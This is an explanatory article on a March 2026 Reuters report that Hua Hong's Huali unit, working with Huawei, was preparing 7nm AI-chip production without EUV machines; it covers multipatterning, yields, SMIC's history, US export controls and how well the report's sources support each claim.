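# Hua Hong's 7nm AI chip project with Huawei

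## How a 7nm chip is made without the most advanced machines

On 16 March 2026 Reuters reported that Hua Hong Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai and China's second-largest chipmaker, was preparing to make 7-nanometre (7nm) chips, which are suitable for artificial intelligence, at its Fab 6 plant. The story, published in Dawn as *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), relied on unnamed sources, three of whom said that the Chinese technology company Huawei had worked with Hua Hong on the process. If it succeeds, Hua Hong will be the second Chinese company able to make such chips, after SMIC, the country's largest chipmaker.

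Neither Hua Hong nor SMIC can buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that leading chipmakers now use to print their finest patterns. So whether the report is believable depends partly on how a factory can make 7nm chips with older equipment and how much that costs.

### Foundries, wafers and dies

Hua Hong and SMIC are both foundries, companies that make chips to other companies' designs. TSMC of Taiwan pioneered the model in 1987 and is still the largest. A foundry's factory, or fab, builds many copies of the same circuit on each wafer, a thin silicon disc 300 mm across. The finished wafer is then sawn into rectangles called dies. Foundries state their capacity in wafers per month, but the number of working chips also depends on the size of the die and on the yield, the share of dies that work.

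"Chip" can mean a single die or the whole package that a customer buys, as the research group Epoch AI notes in a comparison of Huawei with the American chip designer Nvidia. An AI chip package holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and memory, which supplies them with data. Most leading designs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside the logic dies. Thousands of short, densely packed wires join the two, so data moves far faster than it could from memory elsewhere on a circuit board. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each.

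A 7nm line makes only the logic dies. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other factories, and Epoch AI considers HBM, not logic, the tightest limit on Huawei's AI chip output in 2026.

### What "7nm" refers to

The term "7nm" is "simply a commercial name" for a generation of technology, according to the reference site WikiChip. Nothing on a 7nm chip has to measure 7 nanometres, and companies have applied such names differently. Intel's "10nm" process packed its circuits about 10 per cent more densely than TSMC's "7nm" process, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm*.

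A more useful measure is pitch, the distance from one line to the same point on the next. Transistors of this generation carry current through thin upright fins of silicon. A gate that wraps around three sides of the fin switches the current on and off, and a dozen or so layers of metal wiring above connect the transistors to one another. WikiChip lists the pitches for N7, TSMC's first 7nm process:

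| Layer | Pitch | How TSMC printed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fins | 30 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Gates | 57 nm | Double patterning |
| Five lowest wiring layers | 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Next five wiring layers | 76 nm | Single exposure |
| Top three wiring layers | 124 to 720 nm | Single exposure |

The jump between 40 and 76 nm in that table comes from the physics of light.

### Why wavelength limits the finest line

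A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, and its optics shrink the image onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive resist. Developing the resist uncovers part of the surface, and etching then cuts the pattern into the material below. How fine the image can be follows from the Rayleigh criterion, which the Dutch machine maker ASML writes as

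CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ is the wavelength. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are immersion machines that use 193 nm light. A film of water between the lens and the wafer raises their numerical aperture (NA) to 1.35, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. Putting those numbers into the formula gives a minimum feature size of about 36 nm. In practice, the machines print features as small as 38 nm, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*. A line needs a space beside it, so 38 nm features mean a pitch of 76 nm, which is also the limit of TSMC's single exposures.

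EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, less than a fourteenth of the 193 nm used in immersion machines. In 2018, EUV machines could already print lines at a pitch of 26 nm, even with a much lower numerical aperture, according to *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law*, by three ASML engineers. That pitch is finer than any layer in N7 requires. But EUV light is hard to make. ASML's source flattens a droplet of molten tin with one laser pulse and vaporises it with another, 50,000 times a second, and for years the light was too dim for factory use. In 2016, machines in the field ran at 80 watts and exposed 75 wafers an hour, while chipmakers wanted 250 watts before committing to EUV, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*.

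TSMC designed N7 around the DUV machines it already had instead of waiting for EUV. It kept the finest wiring at 40 nm because that is about the smallest double patterning can produce. Volume production began in April 2018, a year before TSMC's first process that used EUV. It is therefore physically possible for a Chinese foundry to make 7nm chips without EUV.

### How one exposure becomes two lines, or four

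The general name for the trick is multipatterning: building one fine pattern out of several coarser steps. In its most direct form the fab splits a layer between two masks and prints the second set of lines in the gaps left by the first. Engineers call this litho-etch-litho-etch. The other family, self-aligned patterning, needs only one exposure for the lines themselves and gets the rest from depositing and etching thin films. Self-aligned double patterning of a 40 nm wiring layer could run as follows, with widths chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

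1. The fab prints a row of temporary core lines at a pitch of 80 nm, which a single DUV exposure can manage, and trims them to a width of 20 nm.
2. It deposits an even film, 20 nm thick, over everything: the tops of the cores, their sides and the floor between them.
3. It etches straight down. The film disappears from the tops and the floor and survives on the sides, so that each core now stands between two thin walls, the spacers.
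4. It dissolves the cores and leaves the spacers. There were two spacers to every core, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. It etches the layer underneath, with the spacers as the stencil.

This method cannot produce fins at a 30 nm pitch, since half of 76 nm is 38 nm. The fab therefore repeats the process. It can start with cores at a 120 nm pitch, which is easy to print, form spacers at 60 nm, etch that pattern into a second core material, and grow new spacers on the sides of the new cores. Removing those cores leaves lines at 30 nm. This quadruple patterning still takes one lithography step, with two spacer depositions, as the equipment maker Applied Materials notes in *Advanced Patterning*.

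*Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a laboratory process that starts with a printed pitch of 90 nm and halves it twice, to 45 and then 22.5 nm. The researchers deposited silicon dioxide spacers, stripped the first cores with an oxygen plasma and the second with a chlorine-based one, and ended with silicon fins 7 nm wide at the top.

In the double-patterning example, a small error in core width makes the gaps uneven. After step 4, some gaps are where a core used to be, and the rest are where two neighbouring cores faced each other. Both should be 20 nm wide. If the cores come out at 22 nm, the gaps alternate between 22 and 18 nm across the whole wafer. This is called pitch walking, and it makes a chip slower and less power-efficient. In the quadruple-patterning study, pitch walking averaged only 0.5 nm. In a production fab, every deposition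 and etch has to be that repeatable, so the result depends as much on the film and etching machines as on the lithography.

Spacers also produce only parallel lines, but a circuit needs lines that stop and start. Cutting them takes further exposures, each with its own mask. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*, ASML's Michael Lercel explained that anything other than a grating needs more exposures than the theoretical number. How many more depends on the layout. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, the analyst chentfred read an SMIC patent application for lines at 24 nm, finer than 7nm chips require, and counted one mask for the cores and up to four for cuts and blocks in a single layer.

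### Overlay

Each added exposure must line up with the pattern already on the wafer, and the error in that alignment is called overlay. If a fab prints lines by litho-etch-litho-etch with 20 nm gaps and the second exposure lands 3 nm too far right, the gap to the right of each line it prints shrinks to 17 nm and the gap to the left grows to 23 nm. Self-aligned patterning avoids this problem for the lines, because the spacers form wherever the cores are. The cut masks still have to be aligned, though, and a misplaced cut can nick the neighbouring line.

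Fabs typically tolerate an overlay error of about 30 per cent of the feature size, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How Overlay Keeps Pace With EUV Patterning*, which ranks overlay error among the most critical limits on yield. ASML cut the overlay error of its immersion scanners from 3 nm in 2010 to 1.4 nm and then 1 nm, Raaijmakers reports in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer*. ASML is not allowed to sell China scanners more accurate than 1.5 nm, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, although DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) mentions reports of a Chinese-made immersion machine in mass production.

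### What the extra steps cost

In 2016 ASML counted 34 lithography steps for a 7nm process with immersion multipatterning, against 9 with EUV. ASML sells the EUV machines, and its comparison probably covers only the finest layers, because its engineers estimated that a whole process would need "up to twice" as many exposures without EUV. In Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges*, Samuel Wang of the market researcher Gartner put a DUV-only 7nm process at more than 80 passes through the lithography machines, compared with 50 for a 28nm process. Wang also estimated that every 1,000 wafers of monthly 7nm capacity would need $160 million of equipment, 60 per cent more than at 28nm. The comparison with 28nm is relevant to Hua Hong because its Fab 6 is publicly a 28nm and 22nm plant.

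More passes mean longer production times and higher costs per wafer. They also give a stray particle or a malformed line more chances to ruin a die. The simplest model of this assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average density D per square centimetre. A die of area A then catches A × D defects on average, and the chance that it catches none is

yield = exp(−A × D)

If a wafer has 0.2 defects per cm², a 1 cm² die has a yield of exp(−0.2), or 82 per cent, and a 4 cm² die has a yield of exp(−0.8), or 45 per cent. On average, 4 cm² of silicon therefore gives 3.3 good small dies or 0.45 good large ones.

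By the same formula, extra steps hurt AI chips most because their dies are large. Suppose, for illustration, that each lithography pass and the work around it adds 0.004 defects per cm². Fifty passes give the density of 0.2 used above. Eighty passes give 0.32, which cuts the small die's yield by a ninth, to 73 per cent, and the large die's by well over a third, to 28 per cent.

Huawei has moved to smaller logic dies. Those in its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, measured about 665 mm² each, and many reportedly came from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced the size to about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. At 0.32 defects per cm², that change would raise the yield from 12 to 28 per cent. Real yields tend to be higher than these calculated figures, because defects cluster and because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and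 sell the rest.

TSMC's later processes give some idea of how much EUV helps. N7+, which used EUV for four critical layers, entered volume production in the second quarter of 2019 with circuits 15 to 20 per cent denser than N7's but only similar yields, according to TSMC (2019). The next process, N6, used more EUV. TSMC says in its description of N6 that a customer can move an N7 design to it without changing the die size and still get a better yield, because the process is simpler and uses fewer masks. But even without EUV, N7 had set company records for how fast its defect density fell. Multipatterning with DUV does not necessarily lead to bad yields, but it leaves less room for error, and TSMC had more experience and freer access to equipment than any Chinese foundry has now.

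### From a working process to volume production

A news report that a company "can make" 7nm chips may refer to any of four quite different achievements.

The earliest stage is a working process, which is a recipe that produces functioning transistors, usually demonstrated on a block of test memory. In a tape-out, a customer sends a finished design to the foundry, which makes a prototype for testing. In test production, which foundries call risk production, the fab makes small quantities while it is still fixing the process. Volume production means steady output at a yield that someone is willing to pay for.

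Even TSMC took 22 months to get from working 7nm test memory to volume production. The blog post *TSMC ramps 7nm and details technology* (aldfinancials, 2018) quotes the company's website, which reported working test memory in June 2016 with "double-digit yields" (which could mean 10 per cent or 90) and risk production in April 2017. Volume production followed in April 2018, by which time TSMC had taped out 18 customer products, according to *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips* (Shilov, 2018). By the end of that year the number of tape-outs had passed 40, according to TSMC's annual report. The choice of process came earlier still. Greg McIntyre of the Belgian research centre imec told Semiconductor Engineering that a foundry has to fix its basic process assumptions about two years before risk production starts.

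In March 2026, Hua Hong was partway through these stages. Reuters reported test production, and one of its sources said that Biren, a Chinese designer of graphics processors, was using the line for a tape-out. The plan was to reach a capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the year. Development at Fab 6 had begun only in 2025, a fast schedule by TSMC's standard and a very fast one for a plant whose best public process was 22nm. The pace would be less surprising if Hua Hong built on an existing process. Heise online finds it plausible that the company is adopting SMIC's 7nm process, which would spare it much of the first stage.

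## 2010 to 2024: SMIC reaches 7nm while Hua Hong makes older chips

At the start of 2020, SMIC and Hua Hong were close in process technology. SMIC had begun volume production of 14nm chips in 2019, becoming the first Chinese company to mass-produce chips with fin transistors, according to AnandTech's *SMIC Begins Volume Production of 14 nm FinFET Chips*. Hua Hong was testing its own 14nm process. SMIC later reached 7nm, while the most advanced process on Hua Hong's public list stayed at 22nm. SMIC gained a large customer that could no longer buy from TSMC, and Hua Hong had good reason to keep making older chips because US rules placed few restrictions on the plants that made them.

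### Huawei loses TSMC

Huawei designs its Kirin phone processors and Ascend AI processors through a subsidiary, HiSilicon. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) write in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers, the only one to use its N7+ process and, with Apple, among the first to use its 5nm process.

The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019. The list names organisations that the US government has "reasonable cause to believe" are acting, or might come to act, against its national security or foreign policy interests, according to *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Suppliers need a licence to provide a listed organisation with goods covered by US export rules,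 and each entry sets out how strictly officials will judge applications. A committee from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

At first TSMC could keep supplying Huawei despite the listing, because most chips made in Taiwan fell outside US rules. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended those rules to chips that foreign foundries make to Huawei's designs with American equipment, and by the end of the year Huawei had lost TSMC as a supplier. Huawei then used Qualcomm processors in its flagship phones, but export controls limited it to 4G versions.

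SMIC was the obvious fallback. In a note quoted by China Daily (2020), Hua Chuang Securities called SMIC's progress at 14nm "very important" to Huawei's position. SMIC planned to reach 15,000 14nm wafers a month by the end of that year, but 14nm was far behind what Huawei had been buying.

In December 2020 the United States put SMIC on the Entity List too. Officials would by default refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, and would consider other applications case by case. Much of the equipment in a 7nm line is also used for older processes, so SMIC could still get licences for it.

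### A bitcoin miner, then a phone

The first known SMIC 7nm chip was in a bitcoin mining machine. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, announced the discovery in 2022. Its *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* says SMIC "appears to have used 7nm technology" for the processor. A follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, found similarities with TSMC's 7nm process and said SMIC took two years to move from 14nm to 7nm. The follow-up's title overstates the case, because SMIC lacked only the most advanced Western equipment and makes its 7nm chips on immersion machines from ASML, as Reuters reported in Dawn.

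A mining chip is a relatively easy first product because it repeats one small arithmetic circuit many times and needs little memory. Making one does not show that a foundry can make everything a phone or AI processor requires. TechInsights wrote only that the chip might lead to a "true 7nm process" with scaled-down logic and memory cells.

There was also some argument over whether SMIC's first-generation process, N+1, counted as 7nm. Its gates and second wiring layer had the same pitch as in TSMC's 10nm process, and its fins were further apart than TSMC's, according to *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022). These pitches suggest that N+1 was at best borderline 7nm, but they don't settle the matter, because a foundry can also pack circuits more tightly by changing their layout.

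The Kirin 9000S of 2023 was much stronger evidence. This phone processor combined several kinds of computing core with graphics and a lot of on-chip memory. SMIC made it on its next process, N+2, and Huawei sold it to the public as the successor to a chip TSMC had made at 5nm. Huawei followed it with two more N+2 processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, so the process was evidently good enough for a regular product line.

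### What teardowns of N+3 found

SMIC's newest known process is N+3. In December 2025, TechInsights identified it in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone, and found it still "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025). Six months later, Ahmad and Wagner published detailed measurements. They had cut through a Kirin 9030 and a cheaper phone chip made on TSMC's N6, imaged both under an electron microscope, and compared them layer by layer.

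Their results may apply to Hua Hong's future process as well as SMIC's. They write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Huali, Hua Hong's logic-chip business, "at the government's direction rather than by choice", but they give no source for this.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Finest wiring pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
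| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

The N+2 pitches in the table follow from the percentage reductions that Ahmad and Wagner report. Designers assemble logic from small blocks called standard cells, and a cell's area is its height multiplied by its width, which is a number of gate pitches. N+3 cut both the cell height and the gate pitch by 9.5 per cent, which makes a cell of the same design 18 per cent smaller. N+2's density is therefore 18 per cent lower than N+3's, or about 93.

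N+3 therefore packs transistors slightly more densely than N6, although TSMC has EUV and SMIC does not. Part of the gain came from layout. SMIC placed the electrical contact to each gate directly above the transistor instead of off to one side, which saves height. N6 does not do this. The rest came from more difficult patterning. The fins sit about 32 nm apart, and Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC used quadruple patterning, printing a single pattern at 128 nm and halving the spacing twice. The finest wiring, at 32.5 nm, is also too fine for double patterning and appears to need quadruple patterning, while N6 uses double patterning for its wiring.

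The fins were taller, narrower and less rounded at the top than TSMC's, which helps the gate control the current. The wiring looked less well made, because the trenches that hold the copper narrowed more towards the bottom in the finest layer than in the layers above. These observations come from a few cross-sections of one product and can't be used to estimate yield.

The Kirin 9030 also uses far more power than its rivals for the same work. Apple's low-power core does 20 per cent more integer arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. SMIC's process accounts for only part of this gap. Apple uses newer TSMC processes than N6, and Huawei's core performs about as well per clock cycle as a 2021 design from the British company Arm. The comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from manufacturing and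 how much from chip design.

Density matters more directly for AI chips because it limits how many arithmetic units fit on a die. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's Ascend 950 uses N+3. Nvidia's Rubin uses a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per mm², twice as many as N+3. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be only about 20 per cent denser than N+3.

### What is known of SMIC's yields

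The only precise yield figure dates from before 7nm. In February 2019, Chinese and Taiwanese technical media put SMIC's 14nm yield at 95 per cent, according to Shilov (2019), in *SMIC To Start 14nm Mass Production in H1 2019*. The article does not give the die size, and without it the yield is hard to interpret. If the dies measured 0.3 cm², for example, the simple defect formula implies about 0.17 defects per cm², and a 4 cm² AI die made on the same process would yield only 50 per cent.

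The evidence for 7nm is vaguer. In March 2026 Reuters reported in Dawn that SMIC's yields had "remained weak", citing unnamed analysts and giving no figure. In June Ahmad and Wagner judged that N+3 did not match N6 on cost or maturity. This also suggests weak yields, but it is not a yield measurement.

Several years of phone sales show that SMIC can make 7nm chips in quantity, but they are weaker evidence that it can do the same with AI chips, which are larger and so more likely to contain a defect. The Kirin 9030 phone chip measures about 140 mm², roughly a third of the area of an Ascend 950 logic die. If 70 per cent of the Kirin dies worked (an assumed figure), the same defect density would leave 36 per cent of the Ascend dies working. Huawei also had no other supplier, so it may have accepted yields and prices that a customer with a choice would have refused.

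### Hua Hong's plants and their products

Hua Hong Group dates from 1996 and has two chipmaking businesses, which for years did different work. The listed one, Hua Hong Semiconductor, concentrates on speciality chips. In the first half of 2020, it earned 38 per cent of its revenue from power devices, which switch large currents, and 35 per cent from chips with built-in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, according to *受益 8 英寸晶圆紧张，12 英寸盈利有望改善*, a study by the broker CITIC Securities (徐, 2020). Most of the rest came from analogue, power-management and radio chips. The company ran three older 200 mm wafer plants in Shanghai and had recently opened a 300 mm plant in Wuxi.

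Products like these gain little from smaller transistors. Power devices have to withstand high voltages, and foundries compete for this business on reliability and price, so Hua Hong Semiconductor had no pressing commercial reason to follow SMIC to 7nm.

The group's other business, Huali, makes logic chips, where smaller transistors do matter. The group set up the company now called Huali Micro in January 2010, according to a Hua Hong Semiconductor annual report. Its first plant, Fab 5, opened in April 2011 as mainland China's first fully automated line for 300 mm wafers, according to Caixin Global's *China’s No. 2 Chip Foundry to Absorb Chipmaking Sibling in State-Backed Consolidation* (2025). Fab 5 mainly runs 65/55nm and 40nm processes. Caixin puts its capacity at 35,000 wafers a month, while TrendForce's *Hua Hong Seeks Controlling Stake in HLMC* (2025) puts it at about 38,000.

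Fab 6 was planned to reach 14nm from the start, before Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier and well before anyone reported a 7nm project. Construction started in December 2016 and the plant began operating on 18 October 2018, Yicai Global reported at the time. The investment was 38.7 billion yuan (about $5.5 billion) for a planned 40,000 wafers a month at processes "from 28 to 14 nanometers".

### The 14nm process that did not reach the public list

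Huali made progress towards 14nm. In January 2020 the group's chief engineer, Zhao Yuhang, announced that the full 14nm process with fin transistors was running from start to finish and that more than 25 per cent of the test memory chips worked, according to uSMART's *港股異動*, a market report. That October another Hua Hong executive, Zhou Weiping, told an industry conference in Shanghai that the yield on the 14nm test memory had reached its target, according to 李 (2020), *以“8+12”架构迎接电子产品的升级换代*. The article does not give the target, and it says the group had reached mass production at "8nm", almost certainly a misprint for 28nm.

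Achieving good yields on test memory is the earliest stage between a working recipe and volume production. Evidence of Huali's 14nm work is sparse after 2020. A mid-2024 copy of Wikipedia's *Semiconductor industry in China* still said Huali was "currently developing" 14nm. In August 2025, TrendForce described Fab 6 as a plant for 28 to 14nm, which matches the original plan and may just repeat it. In March 2026, Reuters found only 28nm and 22nm on the company's website.

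14nm never became a public product. It is unclear whether Huali shelved it, kept it in the laboratory or made small amounts without announcing them. But the 14nm work makes the 7nm project more plausible. A company going from 22nm to 7nm would ordinarily have to learn to build fin transistors from scratch, but Huali had engineers who had built them by 2020.

### US controls that depended on the plant

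The equipment rules of October 2022 gave Huali a strong reason not to advertise a 14nm process. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would require a licence for supplies to any Chinese plant that made logic chips with "non-planar" transistors at 16nm, 14nm or below. In a planar transistor, the current runs along the flat surface of the silicon. Transistors with fins are non-planar, as are newer designs in which the gate surrounds the current on all sides. One aim of the controls was to keep Chinese companies from moving to such transistors, according to American Affairs' *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*. Transistor shape is also a practical dividing line because anyone with a good microscope can see whether a chip has fins, even if the company renames the process.

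The licensing threshold fell between the 28nm and 22nm processes Fab 6 was selling, which use planar transistors, and the 14nm process it had been developing. If Huali had put 14nm into production, Fab 6 would have needed licences for American equipment, and officials start from a "presumption of denial" for Chinese-owned plants.

The rule applied to individual plants, not whole companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if the supplier knew it was going to a "facility" that produced advanced chips. An American company could sell an ordinary etching machine to a 28nm plant without a licence, but needed one to sell the same machine to a 14nm plant next door. The controls were narrow because the government wanted to slow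 China's advanced chipmaking while "interfering with commercial trade no more than necessary", as it wrote in the Federal Register's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Plants making older chips accounted for a large part of that trade.

The United States required a licence to supply some machines to any plant in China, whatever the plant made. In December 2024 it added more equipment to that group and extended its controls over machines made abroad (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). On the same day it put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, including a research subsidiary of SMIC and the toolmaker SiCarrier, which the bureau considered likely to help Huawei obtain advanced chips made in China. It did not add Hua Hong or Huali.

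Hua Hong therefore faced fewer obstacles than SMIC. Its listed company had held a US status called Validated End-User, which made imported equipment easier to buy. In 2020, 徐 thought the company was unlikely to face sanctions. Suppliers could sell Fab 6 most tools without a licence as long as they had good grounds to believe that it made only 28nm and 22nm chips.

That arrangement's obvious weakness was that it relied on what suppliers knew about the inside of a Chinese factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security had partly addressed this by requiring a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials and software even when a supplier did not know whether a plant made advanced chips. But a plant with a published list of older processes did not appear to be such a case. The rule also applied to plants that produced advanced chips, so it arguably did not cover a plant that was still only developing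 an advanced process. Huali could, in principle, have bought American tools for 28nm and later used many of them for 7nm, since the two processes share much of their equipment.

The bureau could also write to individual suppliers and require a licence to supply a named customer if it saw an unacceptable risk that the goods would end up in advanced production. In 2026 it used such letters to stop shipments to Fab 6 and a second Hua Hong site, according to TrendForce (2026).

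## March 2026: what Reuters reported and how well each claim is supported

Fanny Potkin, who reported the Reuters story of 16 March 2026, granted every source anonymity because the project was supposed to stay confidential. Four people supported the main claim, that Huali was preparing a 7nm process, but some details came from only one.

### The claims and their sources

Reuters gave a number of sources for each claim:

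| Claim | Sources | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Huali is preparing a 7nm process at its Shanghai plant | Four | How far the process has got, and its yield |
| Huawei has worked with Hua Hong on the process | Three | What Huawei contributed |
| Huali plans an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, and more later | Two | Whether Huali has the equipment, and how many wafers it will actually run |
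| Biren is using the line for a tape-out | One | Which chip it is, and whether the prototype works |
| Research at Fab 6 began in 2025 with help from Chinese equipment suppliers, including SiCarrier | One "separate source" | Which machines the line uses |

The story probably had five sources, although the second column adds up to 11. The people who described Huawei's role, the capacity plan and Biren's tape-out all seem to be among the original four, and the "separate source" is the fifth.

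Agreement among four people is good support for a story based on anonymous sources if they learned of the project independently. Four engineers from different parts of the project would be much better evidence than four people who saw the same presentation. Reuters did not say whether its sources worked for Huali, its suppliers, its customers or the government.

The story is less clear about how far Huali had got. Reuters wrote in the first sentence that Hua Hong "has developed" the technology, and in the second that Huali "is readying" the process. A later subheading reads "Test production underway", but nobody in the text below it describes Huali running test wafers. The closest thing there is Biren's tape-out, so the evidence that Huali had moved beyond a working process comes from one person.

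Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had achieved the capability, how efficiently it could manufacture, or which major equipment suppliers were involved. Efficiency is the most important unknown for AI chips, because everything the sources said could be true of a line that makes almost no working large dies. SiCarrier's help with research does not establish who supplied the rest of the equipment, and ASML told Reuters that it does not comment on deliveries. The SMIC licence that Ahmad and Wagner later described, if it exists, would explain how Hua Hong achieved the capability.

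Hua Hong Group, Huali, Hua Hong Semiconductor, Huawei, SiCarrier and Biren did not respond to requests for comment. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because confirming a real 7nm project would have put Fab 6's access to American equipment at risk.

### The market reaction

Hua Hong Semiconductor's shares rose 12 per cent that Monday after the report, according to Reuters. AllMind's *Hua Hong shares jump on report of 7 nm AI chip production* reported smaller gains earlier in the day, of 5.3 per cent in Hong Kong and 2.1 per cent in Shanghai.

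The rise in the share price is not further evidence that the process exists, because investors were reacting to the same anonymous sources as everyone else. They were also buying shares in Hua Hong Semiconductor, which did not own Fab 6. It was then Huali's sister company and had only announced, in December, that it planned to buy a controlling stake in Huali. Some of the rise may have been unrelated to Hua Hong, since AllMind also showed GigaDevice, a Chinese designer of memory chips, up 15 per cent that day. SMIC, which stood to lose its position as China's only 7nm foundry, was up by less than 1 per cent.

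### How other outlets changed the story

Many outlets repeated the report, and several made the project sound more advanced than Reuters had. The Decoder's *Hua Hong becomes the second Chinese chipmaker to crack 7nm manufacturing* treats the process as finished, but Reuters said Huali was still preparing it. China Economic Review's *China's second largest chipmaker Hua Hong cracks AI chip tech* does the same in its headline, although its text stays close to Reuters. Huali was at best in test production, and "cracked" would better describe a foundry in volume production.

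Other headlines presented Huali as entering production. heise online's headline said Hua Hong was "reportedly" starting 7nm production, but the article said production was expected to ramp up on a small scale by the end of the year. *China's No. 2 Chipmaker to Begin Producing 7-Nanometer AI Chips* reprinted the Reuters text under a title that turned a capacity plan into a commitment to make a particular product. Brandsit's *China is arming itself with AI chips. Hua Hong implements 7nm technology* described "production lines" in the plural and a race to free China's AI chips from Western suppliers. Reuters had mentioned one line and could not say whose machines it used.

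Some errors made the project look smaller. AllMind reported "thousands of chips per month" instead of a few thousand wafers. A 300 mm wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², the size used in Huawei's Ascend 950, so this understates the planned capacity by a factor of about 140 before accounting for yield. In late April, Tom's Hardware's *US stops exports of chip making tools* described Huali as only "starting to build" a 7nm line, which is hard to reconcile with a customer already using it. Li, in *China's Hua Hong reportedly develops 7nm process*, credited the work to the listed Hua Hong Semiconductor instead of Huali.

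Trivium China's *Hua Hong eyes 7nm chip production* (2026) was the most careful of these articles, saying that Hua Hong would become China's second 7nm foundry "if successful". All of the articles drew on the same Reuters story, so they don't independently confirm it.

### Biren, the one named customer

Biren is the only customer of the 7nm line that Reuters named, and it needed a second Chinese foundry. Founded in 2019, the company drew attention in 2022 with the BR100, a processor it claimed could match Nvidia's H100. The United States added Biren to the Entity List in October 2023, according to Caixin Global's *Cash hungry China AI companies turn to Hong Kong listings* (2025). The Entity List designation stopped it from using TSMC, as The Standard's *China AI chip firm Biren to launch Hong Kong IPO* notes.

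That left SMIC as the only Chinese foundry offering 7nm, and Huawei was its largest 7nm customer. According to a Financial Times report summarised by TrendForce, SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity, which would let smaller designers such as Cambricon, MetaX and Biren secure larger shares of it. These designers were still short of capacity in July 2026, when *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) called SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design.

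A designer cannot prepare a tape-out without the foundry's design kit, which specifies how closely shapes may be packed and how the transistors behave. If the single source is right, Huali's process was settled enough by March for outside engineers to design for it, and Biren thought it promising enough to spend engineering time and money on. That would be progress beyond a block of test memory.

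It would not show that the chip works. Huali would have to take the wafers through every step of the process, which takes months at 7nm, and Biren would then have to test the result and perhaps correct the design and try again. Even a working prototype would not show that Huali could make AI chips economically. If the line had one defect per cm², then by the simple yield formula 82 per cent of 0.2 cm² test chips would work, but only 2 per cent of 4 cm² AI dies. A designer could learn a lot from the few AI dies that worked, but the yield would be too low for a viable business.

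Reuters reported that Biren was using Huali's line for a tape-out. The obvious candidate is the BR20X, Biren's next-generation chip, which the company planned to launch in 2026. However, Zhang and Guo (2026), who had visited Biren's management the week before, wrote on 24 April in the CMB International note *从比伦科技参观中汲取的启示* that the BR20X was still in "physical design and verification for tape-out". So five weeks after the Reuters report, Biren's main new product had apparently not yet taped out.

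The two accounts can both be right. Reuters' source may have meant that Biren was preparing a tape-out at Huali, since a chip's physical design has to follow the rules of the foundry that will make it. Or Biren may have sent Huali a test chip or a version of an older product. Either way, the line was probably not yet making prototypes of Biren's next flagship in March.

Biren has had to publish regular accounts since it listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026. Biren Technology's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*, published two weeks after the Reuters story, mentions "multi-sourcing strategies" and includes "manufactured in China" in the company's mission, but its business review does not name a foundry. Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts the largest supplier's share of purchases at 29.1 per cent, down from 32.0 per cent in 2024, but does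 not name the supplier. That supplier may not be a foundry, because Biren also buys memory, packaging and other components.

Biren already had a source of logic dies for its existing products. Two versions of its BR166, which combines two processor dies with four memory units, entered mass production in August 2025 and a third in December, according to Zhang and Guo. They describe Biren's supply chain as "localized", which suggests that SMIC made any new 7nm dies. Neither they nor the filings rule out that some dies came from stock TSMC made before the 2023 listing.

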